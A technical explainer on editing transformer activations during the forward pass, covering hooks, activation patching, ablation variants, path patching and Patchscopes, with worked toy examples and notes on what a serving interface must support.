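# Editing a language model's activations during the forward pass: what patching, ablation and steering require of an interface

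## What it means to edit a model's computation while it runs

A language model predicts the next token (a word or a fragment of a word) by computing a long series of intermediate results called activations. Each activation is a vector of numbers that the model computes for one token at one place in the network. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer how models turn input into output, record activations to find out what information they hold. They also edit activations by changing them partway through the computation, so that later steps use the changed values. An edit doesn't change the weights the model learned in training, so later runs without the edit are unaffected.

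Activation patching, ablation and steering all work this way. They need write access, which lets a user change activations, whereas read access only returns them. How much a user must be able to change, and where, depends on how information moves through a transformer, the design behind almost every current language model.

### One prompt, from tokens to prediction

The prompt "Time flies", an example from Raschka's *KV cache*, enters the model as two tokens. The model looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding. The embedding is the starting value of the token's residual stream, the running vector to which every later layer adds. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the length of this vector as hundreds of numbers in small models and tens of thousands in large ones.

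A layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from other tokens, and then an MLP (a small feed-forward network) works on each token separately. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write the whole step as a sum, where h is the residual stream at position i after layer l, a is the attention output and m is the MLP output:

h(l, i) = h(l−1, i) + a(l, i) + m(l, i)

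Each layer in this equation adds to the residual stream without overwriting it, so the stream after any layer is the embedding plus everything the layers have added up to that point. Elhage and colleagues describe the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Information stays in it unless a later layer removes it, so if an edit adds a vector after layer 12, both layer 13 and layer 30 can use it.

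Attention consists of several heads working in parallel. For every token, a head computes a query, a key and a value, each by multiplying the residual stream by a learned matrix. It compares the query at position i with the keys at positions 1 to i, converts the resulting scores into weights that sum to one, and takes the weighted sum of the values at those positions. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) shows that a layer's attention output is the sum of its heads' outputs, so a researcher can overwrite one head's contribution without changing the others. Because each head uses only positions 1 to i, a token draws only on itself and earlier tokens.

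After the last layer, the model multiplies the residual stream at the final token, "flies", by an unembedding matrix. This gives a logit, or score, for each token in the vocabulary, and a softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Suppose the token chosen from these is "fast".

The pass over the whole prompt is the prefill. Each further token then takes another pass, a decode step, and in the first of these the model has to process only "fast". It does not recompute "Time" and "flies", because every attention layer has stored their keys and values in a key-value cache. *Caching*, a page in Hugging Face's model library documentation, explains that this reuse is safe because later tokens cannot change the representation of a token the model has already processed. Queries are not cached, since no later token needs them. A user who wants to edit the residual stream at "Time" must therefore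 do it during prefill. When the model processes "fast", it no longer computes that activation, although the keys and values computed from it remain in the cache.

### Hooks

In practice, an edit usually uses a hook, a function that runs when the computation reaches a given site. Many language models run on the software library PyTorch, whose documentation for *torch.nn.modules.module.register_module_forward_hook* describes how this works. After a module, such as one MLP, has computed its output, PyTorch calls the hook with the module, its input and its output. If the hook returns a value, that value replaces the output; otherwise the output passes on unchanged.

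The difference between reading and writing activations can therefore depend on whether the surrounding software accepts a return value. A tool that returns a file of recorded activations after the run provides the same numbers as a reading hook, but too late to change the computation.

TransformerLens, a library for interpretability work, puts named hook points throughout the model. TransformerLens' *The Hook System* explains that each one passes its input through unchanged until a user attaches a function that reads, modifies or replaces it. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Model Structure* lists many such sites in a single layer, including the residual stream entering and leaving the layer, the queries, keys and values, the attention scores before and after softmax, and the MLP's input, inner values and output. The residual stream is an array indexed by prompt in the batch, position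 and vector component, while attention scores have an index for the head and two for position, because each score concerns a pair of tokens. The instruction "edit position 5" is therefore ambiguous for an attention score, although it is complete for the residual stream.

### How far an edit reaches

A toy model with two layers and three tokens shows which later values an edit can change. Each activation is a single number, and the three embeddings are 1, 2 and 3. Each layer adds to a token's value the sum of the values at that position and all earlier ones. This plain sum stands in for the weighted sum of real attention, and there is no MLP. The edit sets the value at position 2 after layer 1 to zero.

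| Position | Embedding | After layer 1 | After layer 2 | After layer 1, with edit | After layer 2, with edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 5 | 12 | **0** | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 25 | 9 | 20 |

The edit changes only two later values, those at positions 2 and 3 after layer 2. Position 1 keeps its values because no information flows backwards along the sequence. Position 3 keeps its 9 after layer 1 because that number was computed alongside the edited one, not from it. If the edit had been made at the embedding of position 2, it would also have changed the values at both positions after layer 1, and the final value at position 3 would have been 17. If it had been made at position 2 after layer 2, it would have changed no other value, and the prediction would have stayed the same because the model predicts the next token from position 3.

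An edit affects only what the model computes later from the edited activation. For an edit to the residual stream between layers, that means later layers, at the same or later positions. An edit inside a layer can also affect the rest of that layer, because a layer computes in stages. Editing one head's output affects the MLP of the same layer at that position, and editing a key or a value affects the attention output of the same layer at that position and later ones.

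### The six parts of an edit

*How to transformer mechanistic interpretability in 50 lines*, a tutorial on the Alignment Forum, contains about the simplest edit possible. A hook just after layer 6 overwrites the residual stream at position 5 with one saved from a run on another prompt, and the forward pass then continues from the edited values. Any edit requires six choices, and the tutorial's code states four of them.

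| Part | What it settles | In the tutorial's hook |
|---|---|---|
| Site | Where in the network | Residual stream after layer 6, counting from 0 |
| Position | Which token or tokens | Position 5, counting from 0 |
| Generation step | Prefill, one decode step, or several | Unstated: whenever the hook runs |
| Value | Which numbers come in | The saved residual stream |
| Operation | How they combine with what is there | Overwrite |
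| Request | Whose prompt the edit applies to | Unstated: every prompt in the batch |

A researcher must specify which generation step and which request to edit, unless the experiment runs only one prompt through one pass. For example, in a decode step that uses the cache, the array at the hook holds only a single new token, so index 5 no longer refers to the sixth token of the prompt.

Patching overwrites the activation at a chosen site and position with one stored from a run on a different prompt, usually during prefill. Ablation overwrites it with zero, an average over many inputs, or the value from a randomly drawn input. Steering adds a fixed direction to the existing activation, often at many positions and at every decode step. Ferrando and colleagues write f(x | do(c = h̃)) for the model's output on input x when the user forces component c to take the value h̃. In this notation, patching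 and ablation differ only in where h̃ comes from. Steering also fits if h̃ is the component's own value plus a multiple of the steering vector, but that value can't be computed until the run reaches the site.

*Origami* (Blum, Silberstein and David, 2026) surveys 20 published methods to work out what a serving engine, the software that runs a model for many users at once, would have to expose. It lists four properties: the primitive (read, write or conditional write), the condition that triggers it, the submodule and the layers. The submodule and layers together make up the site. The value and operation are specified in the user's code. A condition can replace a fixed position or step, since the edit then applies wherever a certain token appears or an earlier activation passes a test. The request is selected by a separate switch. A serving engine needs some way to select it because tokens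 from different users' prompts, some in prefill and some in decode, are packed into one array, where a row's position doesn't identify the request it belongs to.

### Why reading is not enough

Researchers usually read an activation with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property of the input from the activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) constructs a tiny network that contains information it doesn't use. The network takes three numbers and outputs their sum. It has three internal units. A holds the sum of the first two numbers, B the sum of all three, and C the third number. The output weights on A, B and C are 0, 1 and 0, so only B affects the output.

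Probes on A and C are both perfect, so someone with only read access could well conclude that the network adds the first two numbers and then adds the third to the result. Editing A shows that it doesn't. On the input (4, 5, 6), unit A holds 9. If we write that 9 into A during a run on (1, 2, 3), a network that used the partial sum would output 9 + 3 = 12, but this one still outputs 6.

In ordinary language models, too, a direction that can be used to read a concept from activations may have little effect on behaviour. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) compares how accurately a linear method recovers a concept's parent category from activations with how well the directions it finds control the model's word predictions. Accuracy ranged from about 0.5 to 0.9 across four models. The causal score was between 0.35 and 0.7 in most settings, but Qwen3 14B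 often combined reasonable accuracy with little causal effect. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) takes a probe for truthfulness and splits it into the features of a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many components, few of which are active at once. Removing the features closest to the probe's direction rarely flipped the model's behaviour. Choosing features partly by how strongly they were active flipped it nearly three times as often, but still only 17.6% of the time.

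Probes can also miss information that a model uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studies image models that count objects. Tokens in the middle layers influenced the answer even though a probe could barely recover the count from them. A probe could easily recover the count from the final-layer object tokens, but these had no influence on the answer. The model's architecture may partly explain why. As in the toy grid, a value that appears after the last exchange between tokens cannot reach the position from which the model takes its answer. The middle-layer result is harder to explain and more worrying for a user with read access, who would have overlooked the tokens that influenced the answer.

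The simplest way to get causal evidence without editing an activation is to change the prompt. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) gave GPT-2 the words "The nurse said that" and found a probability of 3.1% for "he" and 22.4% for "she", a he-to-she ratio of about 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the ratio was about 13.1. The noun clearly causes the difference, but swapping it changes every activation that depends on the noun, so the swap cannot show which neuron or head carries the effect. To find that out, Vig and colleagues kept "nurse" in the text and set a chosen neuron to the value it would have had under "man".

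Calculation is a stronger alternative to editing. Because the logits come from a sum of component outputs, a user who has the unembedding matrix can multiply a head's recorded output by it to get that head's direct contribution to a token's score, leaving aside the final normalisation. This misses the head's effects through later layers. Gradients include those indirect effects because they estimate how the output would respond to a small change in any activation. Ferrando and colleagues describe a gradient method that scores every connection in the network with two forward passes and one backward pass. But the estimate is a linear approximation, and they report two known settings in which it misses components that matter. It also requires a backward pass, which an interface that only returns activations does not provide. Gradients can select candidate components with little compute, but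 confirming a candidate still requires an edit.

The idea behind these edits predates its use on language models. Causal mediation analysis separates a treatment's direct effect from the part that passes through an intermediary. For example, a drug may cause headaches that patients treat with aspirin, which then affects their recovery. In 2020, Vig and colleagues applied this analysis to language models, treating neurons and attention heads as the intermediaries. They credit Giulianelli and colleagues with altering hidden states earlier, in a recurrent language model in 2018. Geiger and colleagues used interchange interventions, which swap in the representation from a second input, to test whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) later developed the method into a general formal theory. In 2022, Meng and colleagues used causal tracing, in which they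 added noise to the subject of a factual prompt and restored single activations to see which brought back the right answer. In *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), Heimersheim and Nanda list interchange intervention, causal tracing, resample ablation and causal mediation analysis as synonyms for activation patching. They recommend dropping "causal tracing" because people use it both for the noise method and for patching more generally.

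## Activation patching: writing in values stored from another prompt

Activation patching stores an activation from a run on one prompt (the source run) and writes it into a run on another prompt (the destination run). If the model answers the two prompts differently, patching can show which activations account for the difference.

### The procedure

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, use the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The first is the clean prompt, which the model should continue with "Paris". The second is the corrupted prompt. It keeps the sentence and the number of tokens but changes the landmark, so the right continuation is now "Rome". The experiment takes three runs:

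1. Run the clean prompt and store its activations.
2. Run the corrupted prompt and record the logits for "Paris" and "Rome".
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one activation with the stored value from the same site and position. Let the forward pass continue and record the two logits again.

The usual measure is the logit difference (LD), here the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome". Its size varies from one pair of prompts to the next, so researchers normalise it:

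effect = (LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted)

An effect of 0 means that the patch changed nothing, and an effect of 1 means that it fully restored the clean logit difference. Some illustrative numbers:

| Run | Logit for "Paris" | Logit for "Rome" | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 16 | 11 | 5 |
| Corrupted | 10 | 13 | −3 |
| Patched | 14 | 11 | 3 |

The effect is (3 + 3) / (5 + 3) = 0.75, so this one activation restores three quarters of the difference. The result can also fall outside 0 to 1. A patched logit difference of −5 would give −0.25, which means the restored activation pushes the model towards the wrong answer.

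The same 0.75 could arise if the patch left "Paris" at 10 and only lowered the logit of the wrong answer, "Rome", to 7, since the logit difference would again be 3. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the individual logits too. A small denominator can also inflate the effect. If the clean and corrupted runs differ by only 0.1, a change of 0.2 counts as an effect of 2. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) drops pairs with small denominators, which left 229 of 256 pairs in one task. The order of averaging matters as well. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) reports substantially higher percentages when it calculates a percentage for each prompt and then takes the mean.

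The choice of prompts determines what patching can find. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of patching into the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" shows where the model handles the landmark. Using activations from an Italian version of the sentence instead shows where the model represents the language, and may not affect the components that recall facts.

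### Denoising and noising

Denoising, the method used above, copies clean activations into a corrupted run to test whether they are sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising copies corrupted activations into a clean run to test whether the original activations were necessary. With the numbers above, a noising patch that lowered the clean run's logit difference from 5 to 1 would remove (5 − 1) / 8, or half, of the gap between the clean and corrupted runs.

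The two directions can lead to different conclusions about the same component. Heimersheim and Nanda explain this with a component C that depends on two others, A and B.

| How C works | Restore A alone in a corrupted run | Corrupt A alone in a clean run |
|---|---|---|
| C needs both A and B | No effect, because B is still corrupted | Behaviour breaks |
| C needs either A or B | Behaviour returns | No effect, because B still works |

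A researcher who patches in only one direction will therefore miss some components. Denoising can also miss earlier components that the model needs, because an activation from a late layer already contains their results. In a circuit that Heimersheim and Nanda invented to complete "Nobel Peace" with "Prize", an attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer recognises the combination. Restoring the neuron's output is enough to bring back "Prize", even though the model needs the head to compute that output.

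Both directions are in use. *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) describes the three runs in the noising direction. *reward-lens* (2026), a library for studying the models that score answers during training, offers both and uses noising by default. On its scale, 1.0 means a patch completely removed the model's preference, so readers need to know the direction to interpret a score. An interface needs no extra operation for noising, since the user only swaps the source and destination prompts.

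### What the procedure requires

A reading hook can collect the source activations, but the user or the server must store them between the source request and the destination request. The destination request must accept them, with a site and a position for each.

The operation must be an exact overwrite. A user whose interface can only add vectors could imitate one by reading the destination's value and adding the difference, but this fails if another edit changes that value first. For example, if the destination value is 12 and the source value is 20, the user adds 8. If an earlier edit lowers the destination value to 2, adding 8 gives 10 instead of 20. The interface must also preserve numerical precision. Models often compute in 16-bit numbers, and an interface that compresses activations on the way out or back will write in values the model never computed. A simple test is to patch a run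 with its own activations, which should leave the output unchanged.

The user also needs the scores of both answer tokens. Log probabilities are enough, because they differ from the logits by the same amount for every token in a run, and that amount cancels when one answer's score is subtracted from the other's. But an interface that returns only the few most likely tokens may leave out "Paris" in the corrupted run, which would make the difference impossible to compute.

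Some patching experiments require little of the interface. *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (2026) stores one vector, from the final token at one layer of a donor prompt, and uses a hook to write it over the final token's vector in another prompt. Other experiments need values that no earlier request to the same model could supply. *Reason to Rote* (2025) takes MLP activations from an earlier version of the model, before it memorised wrong labels, and writes them into the later version on the same prompt, so the interface must accept an array that the user uploads. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* replaces only the part of an activation that lies along certain learned directions. The new vector therefore depends partly on the activation it replaces, so either the server must compute it during the run or the user must read that activation first.

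### Sending activations or keeping them on the server

The storage for one run, in bytes, is tokens × layers × width × bytes per number. The table counts one residual stream vector per token per layer, at two bytes per number.

| | Short prompt | Long prompt, larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 15 | 10,000 |
| Layers | 32 | 80 |
| Width | 4,096 | 8,192 |
| One vector | 8.2 kB | 16.4 kB |
| All vectors | 3.9 MB | 13.1 GB |

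The smaller dimensions are those of Gaperon-8B, which Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) study in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, transferring 3.9 MB takes about 0.03 seconds each way, and transferring 13.1 GB takes about 105 seconds each way.

The storage needed also depends on the site. In Gaperon-8B, each layer has 32 heads, and each head produces 128 numbers before a matrix projects them to the full width. Storing these smaller vectors for every head takes the same 3.9 MB. Storing each head's contribution after the projection takes 32 times as much, about 126 MB, although the server could recompute those contributions from the smaller vectors.

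If activations go through the client, the user can average them, subtract them, save them for later or write them into another model. For a short prompt, there is little reason to do anything else. For long prompts, it makes more sense for the server to keep the activations and return a short identifier. A later request can use this identifier to have the server write, for example, the stored vector for layer 12, position 4. The request is small, but the stored run takes up 13 GB of the server's memory until someone deletes it. The server needs rules about how long to keep the run and who may use it, and the destination request must reach a machine that can access it.

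A user who needs only a few vectors can avoid most of this by naming the sites and positions to store. A server could also run both prompts side by side and copy the vector across when they reach the chosen layer, which leaves nothing to store. This fails if the user wants to write a value from layer 20 into layer 5, because the destination run has passed layer 5 before the source value exists.

### The number of runs

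A full sweep of the residual stream patches each layer and position in turn. With 32 layers and 15 positions, this takes 480 patched runs, plus the clean and corrupted runs. Each patched run needs one 8.2 kB vector, so the uploads total only 3.9 MB even if every vector goes through the client. The number of requests is a bigger problem. With a network delay of 0.1 seconds each, 480 sequential requests add 48 seconds of waiting. An interface that accepts many separately edited copies of a prompt in one request avoids most of this delay.

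For the long prompt, the same sweep would take 800,000 runs of 10,000 tokens each, so users need to patch positions in groups or patch only a few. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) first patches all the corrupted positions together at each layer, then all the clean ones. It also includes a full map by layer and position, which shows that a small subset of positions accounts for most of the repair.

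Patching smaller components takes more runs. Kulumba and colleagues patched 128 heads across four layers. With their usual 100 prompts and five versions of the corruption, that comes to 64,000 patched runs. No head accounted for more than about 3% of the effect. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend starting with the residual stream before moving to smaller components. Gradient approximations such as attribution patching can narrow the search further, but they introduce errors, which *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) measures and partly corrects.

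### How the corruption and the metric affect the result

By 2023, many researchers were using patching, but they corrupted prompts and scored results in different ways. Zhang and Nanda tested how much these choices mattered and compared two ways of corrupting a prompt. One replaces the key words with similar ones, as in the Colosseum example. The other, which Meng and colleagues had used, adds Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the key tokens, with a standard deviation three times that of the embeddings.

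A comparison of noise and word replacement tested factual recall in GPT-2 XL on 145 pairs of prompts, restoring the MLP activations of five neighbouring layers at the last token of the subject. With noise, the effect of restoring them peaked clearly around layer 16, which had been evidence that the model recalls facts there. Across different numbers of restored layers, the peak was two to five times higher with noise than with word replacement.

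Their second task used 500 sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 small should complete with "Mary". They patched one attention head at a time and counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the mean. The detected heads differed between word replacement and noise. Noise also seemed to disturb the model more than intended. Certain late heads normally gave "Mary" an average of 0.58 of their attention, but under noise they gave the two names 0.26 and 0.21. Restoring a group of earlier heads brought back the full logit difference after word replacement (1.04 on the normalised scale) but only 0.49 after noise.

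The choice of metric also changed the results. Head 11.10 (layer 11, head 10) pushes the model away from the right name, but it went undetected when the metric was that name's probability. After word replacement, the probability averaged only 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than that. The head's measured effect was −0.022, just short of the detection threshold of −0.027. The head was detected with logit difference, which has no such floor. Zhang and Nanda recommended word replacement and logit difference, but they tested only denoising, on models of up to 6 billion parameters.

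Restoring several MLP layers together also gave a peak effect 1.40 to 1.75 times as high as the sum of the effects of restoring each layer alone. To compare the two, a user therefore needs to make several edits in one run.

Later work mostly supports the warning about noise but shows that the effect of noise depends on the site being patched. *Stochastic Chameleons* (2025) still uses noise at three standard deviations. Kulumba and colleagues also used it to study a nine-token Latin trigger that makes Gaperon-8B switch from English to French. They noticed that the corrupted model produced degenerate text in 6 of 10 cases, so they repeated the main measurements with common English words in place of the trigger. At layers 7, 15 and 31 the results agreed within about three percentage points. At layer 3, restoring the final position recovered 1% of the effect with noise and 47% with ordinary words.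 They attribute the gap to heads in the next few layers, which still had to read from the trigger positions, where the noise had left only garbage.

Replacing words is also easier for an interface to support than adding noise, because the user only needs to send a different prompt. Adding noise requires editing the embeddings, and the patched run must repeat exactly the same noise before restoring any activations.

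Logit difference has held up for scoring single patches. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) uses it because it varies more smoothly than probability and gives a steadier normalised score. It is less reliable for choosing between whole circuits, which are sets of components thought to carry out a task together. To score a circuit, researchers overwrite everything outside it and compare the output with the intact model's. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared circuits of equal size and found that this method sometimes gives the better score to the circuit that reproduces the model's answers less well. With a metric that compares the full output distributions, this happened in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method used to find the circuits. It also happened with logit difference and with probability.

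### Path patching

Path patching changes the input to only one later component, while ordinary patching changes the input to all of them. Suppose component A outputs 1, component B doubles A's output, and the model's output is A + B = 3. On another prompt, A outputs 3. Patching that value in gives 3 + 6 = 9, a change of 6. To measure only the path through B, we run B on the new value, save its output of 6, and write that 6 into an otherwise unedited run. The model's output is then 1 + 6 = 7, so the path through B accounts for 4 of the 6, and the direct path from A to the output accounts for the other 2.

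*Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), which worked out how GPT-2 small completes the John and Mary sentences, does this in four forward passes. The sender is the head whose influence is being measured, and the receiver is the query, key or value input of a later head, or the final residual stream.

1. Run the new prompt and store its activations.
2. Run the original prompt and store its activations.
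3. Run the original prompt again with the sender's output taken from the new prompt and every other head held at its original output. The MLPs recompute as usual. Save the value that the receiver would have had.
4. Run the original prompt once more, overwrite only the receiver with the saved value, and measure the logit difference.

The third pass needs an overwrite for each of the model's 144 heads. It also has to save a newly computed value at a site the experiment holds fixed, so the interface must allow reading a value before overwriting it. The fourth pass takes its source activation from an edited run, so it can't use a server that stores activations only from unedited runs.

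Path patching is another reason to keep activations on the server. In a model the size of Gaperon-8B, holding every head fixed on a 15-token prompt means supplying 3.9 MB for each third pass. Trying all 1,024 heads as senders would move about 4 GB through the client for one pair of prompts, and *Interpretability in the Wild* averages over more than 200 pairs. If the request can refer to activations stored on the server, it only has to name the stored run and list the exceptions.

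*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) extends the method to any set of paths. It treats the network as if each component had its own copy of everything it reads, so a head's output can keep its original value for one component and take a different value for another. A hook on the head's output passes the same replacement to every component that reads it, so the user has to edit those components' inputs separately. In a two-layer model, the paper tested a simple account of induction heads, which continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. The paths in that account explained 28.2% of the heads' effect, and adding further paths raised this to 48.6%.

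Searching for paths takes many runs. *APP* (Andersen, Rudman and colleagues, 2025) first discards heads that look irrelevant to the task, removing 56% on average, and then applies path patching to the rest. This reduced the search's computation by 60% to 93%, but the resulting circuits restored an average of 70% of the logit difference, compared with 76% for the full search.

### Patchscopes

*Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) uses patching to get a model to describe an activation in words. The method writes a vector from the source prompt over a placeholder in an unrelated prompt, such as "Tell me facts about X". The model then generates text as if the placeholder meant whatever the vector represents. For the source prompt "Diana, Princess of Wales", vectors from the first two layers of Vicuna 13B produced "Country in the United Kingdom", but by layer 6 the model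 was describing Diana.

Here the destination can differ from the source in prompt, position, layer and model, so the interface must let the user specify the two separately. To move a vector from Vicuna 7B to the larger Vicuna 13B, Ghandeharioun and colleagues first apply a learned mapping, so the server must either run that mapping or accept the mapped vector as an upload. Trying every source layer with every destination layer takes 1,024 runs in a 32-layer model, and each run must generate text instead of returning two logits. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) uses only 15 source layers to save computation.

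The search over layers also makes the results look better. Patchscopes significantly outperformed trained probes on 6 of 12 tasks that involved extracting facts such as a company's chief executive. But Patchscopes was scored as correct if the right answer appeared within 20 tokens for at least one destination layer, whereas the probe's single prediction had to be right.

The key-value cache can interfere with the generated text. If the patch comes after layer 20, the placeholder's keys and values in layers 1 to 20 still come from the letter X, and every later token can attend to them. Ghandeharioun and colleagues suggest this as one reason descriptions become less accurate when the patch is at a later layer.

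A model's prior associations can also override the information in a patched vector. In *Faithful-Patchscopes*, Gong, Yang and colleagues (2026) patched in the vector for "broccoli" from a prompt that described it as purple, and the model still answered "green". Across four models, such associations reduced accuracy by 11.84% to 28.47%. To counter them, the researchers run a second prompt that contains the ordinary word "broccoli" with no patch, and subtract a multiple of its logits from the patched run's amplified logits. This improved performance by up to 33% in relative terms. The method requires an interface that gives the user the logits from both runs at each generation step and lets the user combine them before the next token is selected.

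## Ablation: overwriting with zero, a mean or a random sample

Ablation removes the information an activation carries, to test whether the model's output depends on it. The edit overwrites the activation, as in patching, but the replacement must carry no information about the current prompt. Researchers can choose from several replacements, which can lead to different conclusions about the same component.

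### Four replacement values

Let c(x) be the activation of component c on prompt x. As before, f(x | do(c = v)) is the model's output when an edit sets c to v.

| Ablation | Replacement value v | What the interface must accept |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | A constant |
| Mean | E[c(x′)], the average over a set of prompts | A vector computed earlier, either for each position or for all positions together |
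| Resample | c(x′), where x′ is a randomly drawn prompt | A new donor activation for every test prompt |
| Optimal | a*, the constant that does the least damage | A learned vector |

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, define the last of these as

a* = argmin over a of E[L(f(x | do(c = a)), f(x))]

where the loss L measures how far the edited output is from the original one.

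Suppose a component outputs 1 on prompt A and 7 on prompt B, and the rest of the model squares that number. The normal outputs are 1 and 49. With squared error as the loss, the four methods give four different results:

| Ablation | Value written | Edited output | Loss on A | Loss on B | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2,401 | 1,201 |
| Mean | 4 | 16 | 225 | 1,089 | 657 |
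| Resample | 1 or 7 | 1 or 49 | 0 or 2,304 | 2,304 or 0 | 1,152 |
| Optimal | 5 | 25 | 576 | 576 | 576 |

All four methods delete the information about which prompt the model is processing. Li and Janson call any further damage spoofing, where the new value misleads the later computation. They prove that no replacement chosen independently of the prompt can have a lower average loss than the optimal constant. A random replacement's loss is the average of the losses of the constants it might equal, and the best constant can't be worse than that average.

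Now suppose the component outputs 4 on both prompts. Mean, resample and optimal ablation leave the output at 16, but zero ablation changes it to 0. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) describes the difference by splitting a head's output into its mean and the variation around it. Zero ablation removes both, whereas mean ablation removes only the variation.

### Zeroing the right thing

Zero ablation needs no stored values, but it is easy to apply at the wrong site. An attention layer joins its heads' outputs into one vector, then multiplies that vector by an output matrix, which mixes the heads' outputs. Suppose two heads output 1 and 2, and the matrix turns these into their sum and difference, (3, −1). Zeroing the first head gives (2, −2). Zeroing the first number of the layer's finished output gives (0, −1), which removes part of both heads' contributions.

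Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found this mistake in an existing implementation and tested it on GPT-2 small, using a task in which the model completes a repeated four-word sequence. Across all 144 heads, the effects of the mistaken edit correlated at only 0.057 with those of the correct one, and the two edits' lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. To zero a single head, a user needs write access to the vector that enters the output matrix, but many simple hooks reach only the matrix's output.

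### Which prompts go into a mean

*Interpretability in the Wild* used mean ablation to test its circuit for the John and Mary sentences. The researchers kept the outputs of the circuit's 26 heads at the positions where the circuit uses them, and overwrote all other head outputs with a mean. They had tried zero ablation but found the results noisy, perhaps because later components rely on the average activation as a constant offset.

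Their means came from sentences with three unrelated names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". One name always appears twice in the original sentences, so a mean over those would have preserved the information that a name was repeated, which helps with the task. The researchers also computed a separate mean for each of 15 sentence templates, because the same position has different grammatical roles in different templates. When they ablated everything outside the circuit this way, the circuit kept 87% of the full model's logit difference.

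An interface for this experiment must let the user specify the prompts that go into each mean and supply a separate vector for each site, position and template. In a model the size of Gaperon-8B, per-position means for every head on a 15-token prompt take 3.9 MB, as much as one stored run, and fifteen templates take 59 MB. A single mean over all positions takes only 0.26 MB but loses the differences between positions. The server can keep a running average instead of storing every run.

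When prompts differ in length, the shorter ones have no activations to average at later positions. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) average each position over the prompts that are long enough to reach it. Past the end of the longest prompt, they use the mean over all positions.

### Why resampling needs many donors

The result of resample ablation depends on the donor. In the squaring example, the loss on prompt A is 0 if the donor is A and 2,304 if it is B. The average and standard deviation are both 1,152. The standard error of an estimated average shrinks with the square root of the number of draws, so it takes 400 draws to reduce it to 5% of the average.

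A server that stores 100 donor runs can pair them with the test prompts in many different ways, so the user doesn't need 400 new donor runs for every test prompt. The stored runs take up about 390 MB for short prompts in a model of Gaperon-8B's size. Without storage on the server, the user must upload a donor activation for each draw or run the donor prompt again.

Drawing more random samples reduces only the sampling error. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) separates this error from a circuit's sensitivity to how the researcher constructs the counterfactual prompts. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, avoids random draws by assigning fixed counterfactual prompts to every test prompt. This makes scores comparable, but, as with patching, the choice of prompt pairs determines what the scores measure.

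A researcher who ablates several sites must also decide whether they share a donor. Suppose two heads both output 1 on half of all prompts and both output −1 on the rest. Their sum is always 2 or −2 in normal runs and with a shared donor, but with separate donors it is 0 half the time. Separate donors make sense only for testing whether the model can do without the relationship between the heads. The interface should therefore let the researcher specify a donor for each site in a request.

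### The case for resampling, and a test of it

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) made the best-known argument for random donors and built a method on them. The researcher writes down a hypothesis about which parts of the model compute which features. The algorithm then works backwards from the output and replaces activations in every way the hypothesis permits. Suppose the hypothesis is that component A checks whether the first number in the prompt is greater than 3. The prompts (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4) both pass the check, so A's activation on one should work equally well on the other. If a component supposedly does not matter, its donor can be any prompt. If the hypothesis is right, the model should perform as well after these replacements as it did before.

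Causal scrubbing also requires all the supposedly irrelevant inputs to one component to come from the same random prompt, while other components get new draws. Otherwise the result would depend on whether the researcher had treated an attention layer as one input or as several separate heads. Even so, testing Redwood Research's most detailed hypothesis about a small model that checks whether parentheses balance required combining up to 51 donor prompts in one run. That test recovered 72% of the model's performance, compared with 88% for a less detailed hypothesis.

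When researchers say that a component "doesn't matter", they usually mean that it carries no information relevant to the task. Later layers might still depend on its usual range of values. Zero and mean ablation can write values that the component never produces, so a drop in performance might come from the unfamiliar value rather than the missing information. In the squaring example, mean ablation writes 4, although the component outputs only 1 or 7. A random donor keeps the usual range and breaks only the link to the current prompt.

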